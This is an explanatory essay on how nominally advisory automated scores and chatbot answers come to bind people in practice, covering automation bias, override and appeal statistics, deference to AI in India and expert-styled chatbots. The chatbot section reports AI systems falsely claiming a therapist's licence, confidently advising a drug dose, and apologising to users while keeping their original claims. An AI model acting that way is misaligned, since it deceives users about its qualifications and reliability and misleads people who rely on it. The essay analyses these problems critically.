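# How automated systems' outputs become binding in practice, and how people can contest them

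## When an output that is formally advice works as a decision

Many public bodies and companies use automated systems to help decide, for example, who receives a benefit, a loan, a longer stay in hospital or a visit from an inspector. Often the system only advises. It produces a score, a forecast or a recommendation, and a person or body makes the decision and is responsible for it. Lawyers, philosophers and researchers who study how people use computers have all asked how much this division of labour matters in practice, since an official who nearly always follows the advice has in effect left the decision to the system.

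In a hypothetical case, a city runs a fund for tenants who are behind on rent. Software scores each application from 1 to 100 to estimate how likely the tenant is to keep the home if the fund pays the arrears, and it marks scores under 40 in red. Under the fund's rules, a caseworker makes the decision and may depart from the score for any good reason. One tenant, who scores 31, started a new job the week before. Her letter mentions the job, but the software's data do not yet include it. The caseworker, who has thirty files to close that day, sees the red mark and refuses her application.

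The tenant is the *decision subject*, the person the decision is about. The caseworker, acting for the fund, is the *decision-maker*, the person or body that receives the system's output and is formally responsible for the decision. The score had no formal force, so the caseworker could have paid the grant without breaking any rule. But if the fund's caseworkers refuse nearly everyone in red, the score is *binding in practice*, meaning that it settles the outcome in nearly every case despite having no formal force. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI systems might cause large-scale harm, makes the same general point, that formal authority does not fully describe practical influence because a system may influence the person who holds the right to decide. An output can bind in this sense whether or not it is any good.

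### From a reason to believe to a reason to obey

Philosophers distinguish theoretical authority from practical authority. *Authority* (2004), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a theoretical authority's judgement, such as a doctor's diagnosis, is a reason to believe something. A practical authority issues directives, which are reasons to act.

Writers on knowledge usually use the term *epistemic authority* for what the encyclopedia calls "theoretical" authority, meaning a source that someone treats as better placed than themselves to know the truth on a matter. People treat calculators this way every day, and *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that they are right to, because they understand well enough what a calculator does and cannot do. *Deference* to such a source means adopting its answer in place of one's own judgement, while *reliance*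 means acting on its output, whether or not one believes it.

The tenant's score has, at most, epistemic authority. It is an estimate that she will probably lose her home whatever the fund pays, and it doesn't order anyone to do anything. The order comes from the institution. The fund has a rule against paying the arrears of tenants who would lose their homes anyway, and the caseworker uses the score to decide whether the tenant is one of them. Under the rule, that answer leads to a refusal, which carries the fund's practical authority. The caseworker has deferred to the score on a point of fact, but the tenant has to live with a command, even if she knows for certain that the answer is wrong. None of this gives the software a right to rule. Lazar (2024) makes the related point in *Automatic Authorities* that when those who deploy a system keep effective control of it, they hold the power.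 *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) leaves open whether an AI system could ever have authority over a person, and treats whether people will act as if it did as a separate, practical question.

A score's accuracy alone may not justify treating it as a command. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer that whoever knows best is entitled to rule. He argues that even a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent and only secondarily from expertise. He uses the jury verdict as his model of a decision that binds people even when it is mistaken. Although juries err, a properly conducted trial obliges the jailer to hold the prisoner, within limits, because evidence, cross-examination and deliberation make up a procedure that tends towards right answers.

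Estlund writes about democratic government, but his argument also applies to the rent fund. If the refusal has any authority over the tenant, it is because the fund's procedure requires a caseworker to examine her application. A caseworker who adopts the score without reading the letter keeps the form of that procedure but omits the examination that would give the refusal its authority. Lazar reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that power needs good ends, a proper procedure and the right people exercising it. A more accurate score helps only with the ends. According to *Legitimate power, illegitimate automation*, theorists of automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with accuracy, expertise or public acceptance.

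A serious argument for following the score is that, if the software predicts better than caseworkers do, a caseworker who mixes her own view into the result will on average make it worse and harm tenants. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, grants the appeal of this "track-record" argument but rejects the conclusion that the output should replace the user's own reasons. He argues that users should defer by default to a system of proven reliability, except when the question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the user has information that the system plausibly did not take into account. The tenant's new job falls under the last exception. Lange also thinks that few current systems easily meet the standard for default deference, which includes sustained accuracy, continuing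 checks and some way for users to notice when an exception applies.

His account does not fully refute the reply. Caseworkers who look for exceptions will see some that aren't real, and only evidence from a particular office can show whether their departures from the score do more good than harm there.

### Four routes by which an output comes to bind

The caseworker may simply believe the score, whether the system has a good record or very little evidence behind it. Kapania and colleagues (2022) use the term *AI authority* for an AI system's power to influence what people do without adequate evidence of its capabilities. Its best-studied consequence is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated output even when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system did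 not flag it, and errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested who would catch planted errors by asking 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures from company reports, each presented as an AI system's reading of a table. Participants corrected 82% of the figures that contained a plain slip, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those whose error could be found only by applying the rules for what counts as a valid figure. People with favourable attitudes to AI left more errors uncorrected than sceptics did. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference.

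Online workers checking carbon figures have little at stake, which may limit how far the finding generalizes. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that found none, and those that found the weakest effects, all tested professionals on tasks from their own work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their actions.

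Pressure can make staff follow an output they don't believe. A caseworker may think the score is nonsense and still follow it, because departing from it means a written justification, a supervisor's signature or a bad figure in her annual review. She relies on the score without deferring to it, so telling her about the software's weaknesses will not change what she does. Even a small burden can have some effect. When Beck and colleagues required participants to type in the right value after rejecting a figure, participants rejected fewer. Their overall accuracy did not suffer, since they also made fewer needless corrections, so such a burden is not always harmful. In an office, though, staff can usually agree with a click but must write a memo to disagree. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that a reviewer needs adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse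 for approval to offer real protection.

Law or contract can also give the output weight. The city's rules might create a presumption of refusal for scores under 40. A bank that co-finances the fund might agree to cover losses only on grants with scores above that threshold. In either case the caseworker formally keeps her discretion, but the consequences of using it now fall on someone who will resist them. European data protection law treats some scores as decisions in their own right when the body that receives them relies on them heavily enough.

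Finally, an automated output can become binding because the person it affects finds the decision hard to challenge. A refusal that nobody disputes stands, however flawed the score behind it. Earlier research on American state governments, summarised in *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021), found that people received no notice of a decision, an inadequate explanation, or too little information about how to appeal. They could in principle go to court, but cost, time and ignorance of their rights kept many away. Private companies do not necessarily do better. In a survey of 519 social media users that the paper describes, 230 had appealed against a platform's removal of content, and many of those had found no instructions for appealing or had never received an answer.

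*Contestability* is a person's practical ability to learn the reasons for a decision about them, dispute it before someone who can change it, and obtain a remedy. All three parts are necessary. If the fund sends the tenant a full explanation and an address to write to, but the clerk who opens the letters cannot reverse the decision, she cannot contest it. Contestability differs from what computer scientists call recourse, which is a person's ability to change a model's output by changing the inputs, for example by paying down a debt and applying again in six months. Recourse treats the first refusal as correct, but the tenant's complaint is that the refusal was wrong.

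The routes often occur together. In the invented case, the caseworker half believes the score, has no time to check it, and can expect that the tenant will not appeal. Separating the routes is still useful because a remedy for one may leave the others untouched. Better training, for example, can change how much a caseworker believes the score, but it does not help one who already distrusts the software and follows it because she fears her supervisor.

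### Why a high rate of agreement proves little

Organisations that use advisory systems can usually report an *override rate*, the share of outputs that the decision-maker does not follow. A low rate does not by itself show either that decision-makers are rubber-stamping the outputs, as critics conclude, or that the system is good, as the organisation concludes.

Suppose the rent fund has a north office and a south office. Each handles 1,000 applications, and in each the score points to the right decision 960 times and the wrong one 40 times. The right decision here is the one that a careful reading of the whole file would support. Both offices follow 95% of scores, but only the south office reads the files. The north office departs from one score in twenty regardless of what the file contains.

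| | North office | South office |
|---|---|---|
| Right scores followed (of 960) | 912 | 946 |
| Wrong scores followed (of 40) | 38 | 4 |
| All scores followed (of 1,000) | 950 | 950 |
| Wrong decisions | 86 | 18 |

Both offices override 5% of the software's scores, but the north office makes 86 wrong decisions and the south office makes 18. The north office follows 38 wrong scores and rejects 48 right ones. The software alone would have made 40 wrong decisions, less than half as many as the north office.

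The reason is arithmetical. Let *e* be the share of scores that are wrong, *r* the share of right scores that staff follow, and *w* the share of wrong scores that they follow. The rate of agreement is then

(1 − *e*) × *r* + *e* × *w*.

The goal is to find *w*, but when *e* is 4%, moving *w* from 0 to 1 changes the rate of agreement by only four percentage points, and a slight difference in *r* can hide that change completely. As the system improves, the rate of agreement reveals less about the people who are supposed to be checking it.

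A direct test would avoid this problem. An auditor takes 100 old files, replaces the true scores with wrong ones that the documents plainly contradict, and mixes the files into the day's work. The auditor stops any resulting decision before it reaches a tenant. If the offices behave as before, the north office will follow the wrong score in 95 of the 100 files and the south office in 10.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines the child welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. A tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20 and labelled the highest-risk cases "mandatory", a label they could set aside only with a supervisor's approval. For some time, a software fault caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs, so workers saw different scores from those the model should have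 produced. The fault came close to an experiment in which workers are deliberately shown wrong scores, which nobody could ethically run with live allegations of child abuse.

Workers opened an investigation in 66% of the cases that carried the label, and in 57% of those that carried it only because of the fault. They did better when the tool had understated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those with understated risk, compared with around 30% of the rest. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that the workers were not following the score blindly. They think it mattered that the staff could still see the underlying records and had learned the job before the tool was introduced.

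That is a fair reading, with two qualifications. First, a "wrong" score here is one that differs from the score the model should have produced, often only slightly, and that score may itself have been wrong about the child. Second, 57% is well above the hotline's overall investigation rate of about 45%, but we cannot tell from the study how many of the mislabelled families the workers would have investigated without the label.

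Counting how often people change their minds has the same problem. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved to the system's side of a clinical threshold. Twenty-nine of those moves corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one. The paper gives the rate of automation bias as about 7%, which is 38 divided by all 560 assessments. That total includes every case in which the system was right, so a more accurate system would have produced a lower rate even if the experts were equally credulous.

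Two other figures describe what happens after the decision. The *appeal rate* is the share of adverse decisions that people challenge, and the *overturn rate* is the share of challenged decisions that a reviewer reverses. Suppose the fund refuses 1,000 tenants, 20 of them appeal, and reviewers reverse 12 refusals. The appeal rate is 2% and the overturn rate is 60%. From the same data, a manager can truthfully report that 98.8% of refusals stood, and a tenants' union that reviewers reversed most of the refusals they examined. Neither number is the error rate, because tenants who appeal may have stronger cases than the rest, or just more free time and easier access to a lawyer, and some reversals will rest on documents that the caseworker never had. Estimating the error rate would require reviewing a random sample of the 980 unchallenged refusals.

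### Why compliance is weak evidence of acceptance

Nine hundred and eighty tenants did not appeal, but this does not show that most of them thought the refusal was fair, because the burden of appealing could have deterred tenants who thought it was unfair.

Suppose the fund also uses software to detect improper claims, and relies on its output to demand that a tenant repay £400. Disputing the demand would cost her £600 in advice and lost wages, which she could not recover. Even if she were certain to win, she would lose £200 more by fighting than by paying. Financially, a challenge is worthwhile only when the chance of success multiplied by the sum at stake exceeds the cost, so no chance of success would be high enough here. If the cost fell to £100, a challenge would be worthwhile for anyone who put her chances above one in four. The number of challenges would rise sharply, although nobody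 would have changed their mind about whether the demand was correct.

People also comply for reasons unrelated to whether they owe money. The tenant with the score of 31 may leave her flat before the landlord sues, because an eviction judgment would show up when she applied for another. Another tenant may sign a repayment plan because the fund will otherwise close her file.

Political philosophers have argued for centuries over a similar inference, that people consent to a government because they live under it. David Hume, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, answered with the example of a man carried aboard a ship against his will. His only alternative to obeying the captain is to jump into a stormy sea, so staying on board does not show that he accepts the captain's authority. The contemporary philosopher A. John Simmons argued that silence or conduct counts as consent only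 if everyone understands it that way, it is clear when and how to consent, consenting is not difficult, and the consequences of dissent are not prohibitive. A tenant's payment of £400 to avoid spending £600 fails the last condition, and it also fails the first if no one told her that payment would count as agreement.

Critics of Hume's argument point out that people often bind themselves to escape something terrible, as when soldiers promise to lay down their arms in return for their lives, and such promises do seem to hold. This counts against the view that hardship cancels every promise, and the tenant's repayment plan may well be enforceable. But even if the plan binds her, her signature doesn't show that she believes the software was right. An office that counts it as a sign of satisfaction learns nothing about the quality of its scores.

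Some people *comply under protest*, meaning they do what a decision requires while reserving the right to dispute it. The tenant pays the £400 by the deadline to avoid a penalty and states in writing that she does not accept the debt. Whether this statement protects her right to dispute the debt depends on the law and the fund's rules. If the fund's only form has a single box, marked "I agree", its records won't distinguish her from a tenant who did owe the money.

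## Why people accept AI decisions: a study of users in India

Many people comply with automated decisions without protest because they assume the system is right. Most early research on responses to AI took place in communities that were sceptical of it, so it showed little about how far this assumption can go. In *Because AI is 100% right and safe*, Kapania, Siy and colleagues (2022) interviewed 32 people and surveyed 459 in India, where people often see AI as something to aspire to.

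In the survey, 79.2% of respondents were willing to accept an AI system's decisions. They were users of AI rather than officials who apply it, so the finding applies more to the tenant refused by the rent fund than to the caseworker who reads her score.

### Authority from outside the system

A high rate of acceptance would not be worrying if people had good evidence that the systems worked. Kapania and colleagues use the term "AI authority" for influence without such evidence. Milella and Cabitza (2026), in *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, summarise the Indian finding similarly, saying that users often grant authority for reasons that are unrelated to the system and do not reflect how reliable or useful it is.

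A hypothetical borrower might trust a lender's software because her payment app has never failed her, because the lender is famous, or because the last loan officer she met wanted a bribe. She cannot learn from any of this how often the software wrongly refuses people like her. The bribe may still give her a sensible reason to prefer the software, since even a mediocre system could treat her better than a corrupt officer, but it gives her no reason to think that a particular refusal is correct.

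People also reason about AI by analogy with humans. In CNTI's study *Where Information Comes From*, interviewees in India and the United States often assumed that a chatbot had read and understood the sources it linked to. If people trust a system because of such an analogy or its brand name, publishing its error rate may do little to change their trust.

Kapania and colleagues found that AI's authority was evident in four user attitudes, which they call attitudes of vulnerability: faith, forgiveness, self-blame and gratitude. Each can weaken or prevent a complaint. A borrower with faith in the system's abilities will take a refusal as proof that she is a bad risk. If she notices a mistake, she may forgive it as normal for a new technology. If she blames herself for a bad or biased result, she may never think of complaining. And if she is grateful to have access to the service at all, complaining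 can feel ungracious.

### How self-blame prevents a complaint

To complain, people have to think that something went wrong and that someone else is responsible. People who blame themselves still think something went wrong, but they don't hold anyone else responsible. Suppose the borrower applies for a loan through an app, and the lender's software refuses her because it has confused her with a woman of the same name who defaulted. She can tell that something is wrong, because she has always paid her debts. But she decides she must have filled in the income box badly, types everything in again, and is refused again. She ends up borrowing from a moneylender at a much higher rate.

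An appeal form at the bottom of the refusal would not have helped her much, because she would have assumed it was for people the lender had treated unfairly, and she did not think she was one of them. She sought recourse by changing her inputs, when the circumstances called for a challenge. The lender's records show that she applied twice and never complained.

Self-blame also makes complaints an unreliable measure of errors. Imagine that the lender wrongly refuses 100 people a month and that one in five of those who suspect a mistake complains. If all 100 suspect a mistake, the lender receives 20 complaints. If 70 blame themselves instead, only 30 suspect a mistake, and the lender receives six. A manager who watches only the complaints would think the software was better in the second case, even though it made just as many errors. Kapania and colleagues warn that a high tolerance for such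 failures could lead to irreversible harm to individuals and society.

### How far the finding reaches

It is easy to tell a researcher that you accept AI decisions, and some of the people who said so would surely fight a real refusal. Stated attitudes can also understate acceptance. In a large international study, 46% of people were willing to trust AI systems, according to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*. Yet 66% said they relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy, according to University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The first figure is for the public and the second is for people at work, but together they suggest people may rely on systems they would hesitate to say they trust. Records of what people actually did, like those from the Allegheny County hotline, are better evidence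 than either figure.

Whom the Indian sample represents matters more than its size. A random sample of 459 people would give a margin of error of about four percentage points around the 79.2% figure, but it would be too small to show how acceptance varies across a country of more than 1.4 billion people who differ greatly in language, income and internet access. The survey also came out in the spring of 2022, some months before ChatGPT's release, so respondents had had little opportunity to see a general-purpose chatbot make mistakes.

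In an American experiment described in PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI*, 1,502 adults read fictional conversations in which someone sought health advice. They trusted human nurses more than AI, although the intuitiveness of the advice mattered most. This seems to contradict the Indian result, but the two studies measured different things, so they don't show that Indians are credulous and Westerners are not. Someone can prefer a nurse and still accept an AI system's diagnosis when no nurse is available.

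A newer survey suggests that acceptance remains high among affluent Indians. The polling company Ipsos (2026) interviewed 1,000 of them online for its annual survey of attitudes to AI. It found that 80% trusted AI not to discriminate and 63% fully trusted it to deliver without needing to verify the output. Ipsos presents these results under "Trust, but Verify" and concludes that many users treat AI as an assistant rather than an infallible authority. That conclusion fits poorly with the finding that a majority saw no need to verify. Respondents were also more comfortable with AI in healthcare and financial services, where an adverse output can lead to someone being refused treatment or a loan, than in politics or news.

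These results are weak evidence about the views of poorer or rural Indians. In a release on the same survey, which it carried out in March and April 2026, Ipsos acknowledged that the respondents were from a higher socio-economic class and were more urban. Many Indians are also nervous about AI. *Public Opinion* (2026), part of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, reports that nervousness about AI rose more sharply in India between 2024 and 2025 than in any other country surveyed. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, according to Apeejay News' *65% Indians trust the government to regulate AI responsibly*, 65% of Indians were excited about AI and 66% were nervous, so at least 31% must have been both. This nervousness need not lead more people to challenge decisions, since a borrower who fears the software may also fear what will happen if she annoys the lender.

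### Who defers

Milella and Cabitza looked for personal traits associated with deference to algorithms. They use the word *algority* for a person's tendency to grant authority to an algorithm where they might otherwise defer to a human expert. Between November 2022 and January 2024, their questionnaire went first to computer science students at a university in Milan and then spread through personal contacts. More than 60% of the 610 people who completed it were under 26.

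The questionnaire measured each person's trust in automation, respect for authority and belief that automation performs perfectly. Respondents then answered questions about scenarios, such as whether they would want AI or humans to judge a criminal case, conduct a job interview or assess their creditworthiness, and whether they would follow a navigation system or a friend who suggested another route.

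In most of the scenarios, people who trusted automation more were slightly more inclined to defer. The strongest correlation, between trust in automation and willingness to see AI replace experts, was 0.26 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring that figure shows that trust accounts for roughly 7% of the variation in how people ranked on that question. For creditworthiness, the correlation was 0.16, so trust accounts for less than 3% of the variation. Milella and Cabitza conclude that differences this small are unlikely to be noticeable in practice.

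People who scored high on respect for authority were slightly less willing to have AI judge a criminal case (a correlation of −0.11). This is evidence against the idea that people defer to AI just out of a general habit of obedience, but it isn't conclusive, because the correlation is weak and the participants were mostly young Italians.

In the criminal scenario, respondents who wanted humans and AI to decide together trusted automation more than those who wanted humans to decide alone. The difference was again small, but it suggests that support for joint decisions can reflect confidence in the machine. People who hold this view may not be very suspicious reviewers, which could weaken the popular remedy of keeping a human involved.

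Attitudes may have predicted so little because the questions were too crude, or because the situation matters more than the person. The study cannot separate these explanations because participants answered questions about hypothetical choices, without the pressures of a real office or a real debt.

### When deference is warranted

None of these surveys shows that the respondents were wrong to accept the decisions. If a system diagnoses illness better than the only available doctor, accepting its diagnosis could be sensible even for someone who understands nothing about it. The philosopher Rico Hauswald uses the term *artificial epistemic authorities* for AI systems that play the role of a human expert. Lange builds on his work and argues that some systems plausibly qualify, because what matters is being in a better position to know, and a system can be in that position without beliefs or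 intentions of its own.

Lange adopts a definition from Christoph Jäger under which a source is an authority for someone only if it is much better placed than they are and they correctly believe that it can help them. The belief must be true, but the definition doesn't restrict how the person came by it. A borrower who trusts an excellent system because of an advertisement would therefore meet the belief requirement, but only by luck, since the same advertisement would have led her to trust a bad system just as much.

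*Preemptionism*, a view that Linda Zagzebski developed for human authorities, holds that when someone has good grounds for regarding a system as an authority, its answer should replace their own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them. The case for this view is the track-record argument from the rent fund. For example, imagine 100 yes-or-no questions on which a system is right 90 times and its user 70 times, with unrelated errors.

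| | User right | User wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 63 | 27 |
| System wrong | 7 | 3 |

The user and the system disagree on 34 questions, and the system is right about 27 of them. A user who always follows the system gets 90 right. If she goes with her own answer in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she gets only 80. Mixing in her own judgement lowers her score, even though that judgement is fairly good.

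To beat the system, she has to overrule it in some of the seven cases where it is wrong and she is right, without overruling it too often in the other 27. If she rightly overrules it four times and wrongly once, she gets 93 right. If she rightly overrules it five times but wrongly ten times, she gets 85. The preemptionist can accept this and reply that people are usually bad at telling these cases apart.

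Lange argues that three familiar objections to preemptionism become stronger when the authority is an opaque AI system. First, even a good authority may have missed something that the layperson knows. A patient can ask a doctor whether she has considered a symptom, but users of an opaque system with an impressive record are likely to assume that it already accounts for whatever they know. The caseworker at the rent fund could easily assume that the score reflected the tenant's new job.

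The second objection is that preemption can trap people who have learned to trust the wrong authority. A human expert who lacks the relevant knowledge may contradict themselves or depart from the accepted methods of their field. Lange says AI systems lack these clear signs of failure and do not show hesitation or self-doubt. They may also shape what their users see, which makes contrary evidence harder to find.

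Finally, preemptionism requires people to give up their own grounds for a belief, and an opaque system may not provide any others. A doctor who drops her own reasoning and accepts an unexplained diagnosis cannot explain it to the patient or check it against later symptoms. Over time she may also lose the skill she needs to notice a mistake.

These objections do not show that people should never defer to an opaque system. People can test a system by comparing its answers with what later turned out to be true, and a good result is evidence of reliability even if nobody can explain how the system works. The objections are strongest when nobody has tested the system, or when the case at hand differs from those in the test.

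Lange's alternative is a *total evidence* view, which treats the output as one reason among others, though often a weighty one. In practice it stays close to preemptionism because it keeps the default deference already described. A preemptionist could probably accept most of his exceptions, since they give reasons to doubt that the system deserves its authority in the case at hand. The two views differ mainly on the exception for new evidence, where the system is generally reliable but the user knows something that was plausibly not factored into the output.

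Lange's argument is stronger on that point. A system's record shows how well it does with the information it usually receives, but it is much weaker evidence about a case where a decisive fact is missing. His view is harder to apply, though, because he does not specify how much one new fact should count against a long record. He suggests, among other things, giving the system the missing information and running it again. That would work for the tenant if the software had a field for a new job, but many scoring systems accept only a fixed set of inputs.

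### Why accuracy does not settle legitimacy

If a lender's software passes all of these tests, a borrower has good reason to believe its estimate of her, but she may still object to the power the lender exercises with it. Lazar uses the term *automatic authorities* for automated systems that people use to exercise power over others by substantially determining what those others may know, what they may have and what their options will be. He argues that even when people use this power well, it raises objections based on individual freedom, social equality and collective self-determination. For example, even a generous lender has a superior position in a relationship that the borrower has no part in shaping.

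Lazar's best example is from the COVID-19 pandemic, when health authorities hoped to use smartphones to trace the contacts of infected people. A central database would have worked better with manual tracing but given people less privacy. Google and Apple, whose software ran the phones, chose a decentralised design that could not support manual tracing. That may have been the right balance, but Lazar objects that two companies chose it for everyone, when the decision belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries. Knowing the benefits and drawbacks more accurately would not have given the companies the right to make it.

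On procedure, Lazar holds that those who govern with AI should treat like cases alike, give people a chance to understand and contest decisions, and face review and possible dismissal if they persistently abuse their position. He accepts that not every use of AI has to meet such strict standards, and that enough good might outweigh the objections to power. He suggests judging how serious a case is by how much the power can do to a person, how much of their life it covers and how many people are subject to it. A system that recommends songs would then need far less justification than one that decides who gets a mortgage.

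Nearly four in five of the Indian respondents were willing to accept AI decisions, but that does not mean they agreed that nobody should be able to review those decisions. Philosophical doubts about legitimacy are therefore still relevant. More than 90% of the affluent Indians whom Ipsos interviewed wanted organisations to be open about when and how they use AI. And where people accept a decision because they blame themselves, they have misjudged who was at fault, so their acceptance is poor evidence that they endorsed the lender's power.

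Letting people dispute decisions can also help show when deference is warranted. Lange's exception for new evidence is useful only if someone produces that evidence, and often the person who has it is the subject of the decision, like the tenant who knows about her new job or the borrower who knows she has never defaulted on a loan. When the borrower assumes she filled in the form badly, the lender doesn't receive the complaint that could have revealed that two customers had been confused. It may then count the rejection of her loan as a correct decision by the software, which would give the next borrower slightly more reason to trust it.

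## Chatbots that present themselves as experts

A lender's software can settle a loan application because the lender acts on its output. No institution enforces a general chatbot's answers, but they can still determine what someone does. Suppose the tenant whom the rent fund refused asks a chatbot whether she can appeal. The chatbot replies, in the style of a housing lawyer, that the deadline was 14 days and has passed. The deadline is actually 28 days, and she has a week left, but she gives up. No official blocked her appeal, and the fund's records list her only as a tenant who did not appeal.

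### Stated and implied expertise

Some chatbots explicitly claim to be qualified. In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America led a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, about therapy characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. Thubron's *Character.AI and Meta "therapy" chatbots spark FTC complaint* reports that one Character.AI bot was labelled "I'm a licensed CBT therapist" (cognitive behavioural therapy) and had exchanged 46 million messages with users. That figure doesn't show how many users believed the label, since many people use the site for role-play.

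A chatbot that falsely claims to be a licensed therapist misleads people about oversight as well as training. A real licence identifies a board that can investigate the therapist and stop them practising, so a patient who believes the claim may think they have this protection when they don't.

Users can check a stated licence against a public register, but they have nothing to look up when a chatbot only implies that it is qualified. David Rosenthal, a Washington man who is suing OpenAI, alleges that ChatGPT told him "it's okay to take one (25mg) now" when he asked about combining an antihistamine with Adderall. In the exchanges described in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, the chatbot gives an exact dose and a confident answer, as a doctor might, but doesn't claim to be one.

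A language model can discuss drug doses and interactions in fluent detail whether or not its advice is right. Such fluency is a fair guide to competence in people, because someone who can discuss these subjects in detail has usually studied them.

Many chatbots also display reasoning steps. These come from the *chain of thought*, the text that a model generates before its final answer. Generating this text tends to make the answer more accurate, but the steps do not always match the process that produced the answer, and users often see only a summary or a label such as "analysing". *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that such displays make a system look like a thinking being, which makes deferring to it conceivable. The displays do not cause deference by themselves, because people do not defer to everyone who can think. They defer only when they also believe that the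 system knows better than they do.

The paper argues for this account but reports no experiment of its own, and most of the experiments it cites concern other kinds of explanation. In experiments on diagnosing skin conditions, explanations increased automation bias among lay participants, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. In another study, some participants saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't". These results support a general worry about explanations, but they don't show that a chatbot's displayed steps increase deference more than a bare answer would.

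The paper nevertheless recommends discouraging people from asking models for reasons. This goes further than its evidence supports, because reasons can also expose a mistake. If the chatbot had shown the tenant that it took the 14 days from another city's rules, she could have caught the error. The size of this benefit depends on how many users check, and the paper cites research suggesting that very few do. Fewer than 1% of people who saw one of Google's AI-written search summaries clicked through to a source.

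### How often users hand over decisions

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this behaviour in real conversations. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The study covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had one Claude model filter out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rate the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales, two of which directly concern deference.

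| Rating | Authority projection | Action distortion potential |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | The user occasionally treats the AI as the expert in some area | The user seeks direction on minor decisions but keeps control |
| Moderate | The user regularly places the AI's judgement above their own | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions |
| Severe | The user submits to the AI as a supreme authority | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

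The action scale measures the risk that people who delegate personal decisions will act against their own values. Sharma and colleagues call authority projection an "amplifying factor", a condition that may make harm more likely. They do not count it as a harm, because people often have good reason to treat a doctor as an authority.

Severe cases were rare. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations received a severe rating for delegated action, and more than one in 10,000 received one for authority projection. Risk varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those on health and wellness, carried a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Fewer than 1% of conversations on software development, which made up about 40% of the total, carried that level of risk.

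The researchers examined 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe delegation but only 539 with moderate or severe authority projection. This suggests that people can hand over a decision without saying that the AI knows best. They ask what to do, reply "perfect" and use the answer. The figure of 539 is too high because the classifier wrongly included conversations in which users posed as the AI's master. In the genuine cases, users most often treated the AI as an expert, mentor or adviser.

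About 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018%) also showed signs that a user had acted against their own values. Typically, these users had sent a partner or relative a message that the AI drafted and then regretted it, with remarks such as "It wasn't me." In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that a user had adopted a false belief. Some of these users then ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions, and most still held the belief when the conversation ended. Users rarely pushed back against the AI's moral verdicts, and only somewhat more often against its instructions.

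Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion had higher ratings than average. Users rated conversations well below average when they had come to regret an action, but above average when they had adopted a false belief. A company that relies on ratings will therefore notice advice that people regret but miss advice that still misleads them. Lenders who count complaints similarly miss borrowers who blame themselves.

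The researchers probably undercount harm because each transcript covers only one conversation. They cannot see what a user did afterward, and someone who regrets following advice may never return to say so. The ratings are also rough. More than 95% came within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so "moderate" counts as close to "severe". The data come from one company's product, and users of other chatbots may behave differently.

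The study did not establish whether the advice was good, and some people may have been wise to delegate a decision. The figures for how often users gave up control therefore don't measure how often they ended up worse off.

### When the user objects

Within a conversation, a user who doubts a chatbot's answer can challenge it only by objecting. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) tested how 14 models respond to objections. The models ranged from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 to small ones that people can run on their own computers. Each answered 210 questions that asked for a fact, an explanation or advice in fields such as health, law and finance, and then received a scripted objection.

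The researchers drew six types of objection from studies of human conversation. A user could say that the claim was false, it lacked evidence, the model was incompetent, the answer contradicted established knowledge, the model had no right to advise, or its advice could cause harm. Each objection had mild, medium and strong versions. The 32,340 replies were coded for whether the model kept its claim, whom it treated as the authority, how it handled the disagreement socially, and what support it offered.

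Models validated the user in 85% of replies and kept their original claim in 65%. A third of replies contained an explicit apology, but 59% of those still kept the claim. Models softened the claim in 18% of replies, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with a different one in only 1.5%. If the tenant tells the chatbot that 14 days can't be right, she may get an apology and assume the answer has changed when it is still 14 days.

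Models were least likely to stand by their advice when the user said the models were not qualified to give it, and most likely to do so when the user said it lacked evidence. After an objection, they deferred to an outside expert or source in 57% of replies on health advice and 49% on legal advice. A user who never objects may not see that referral.

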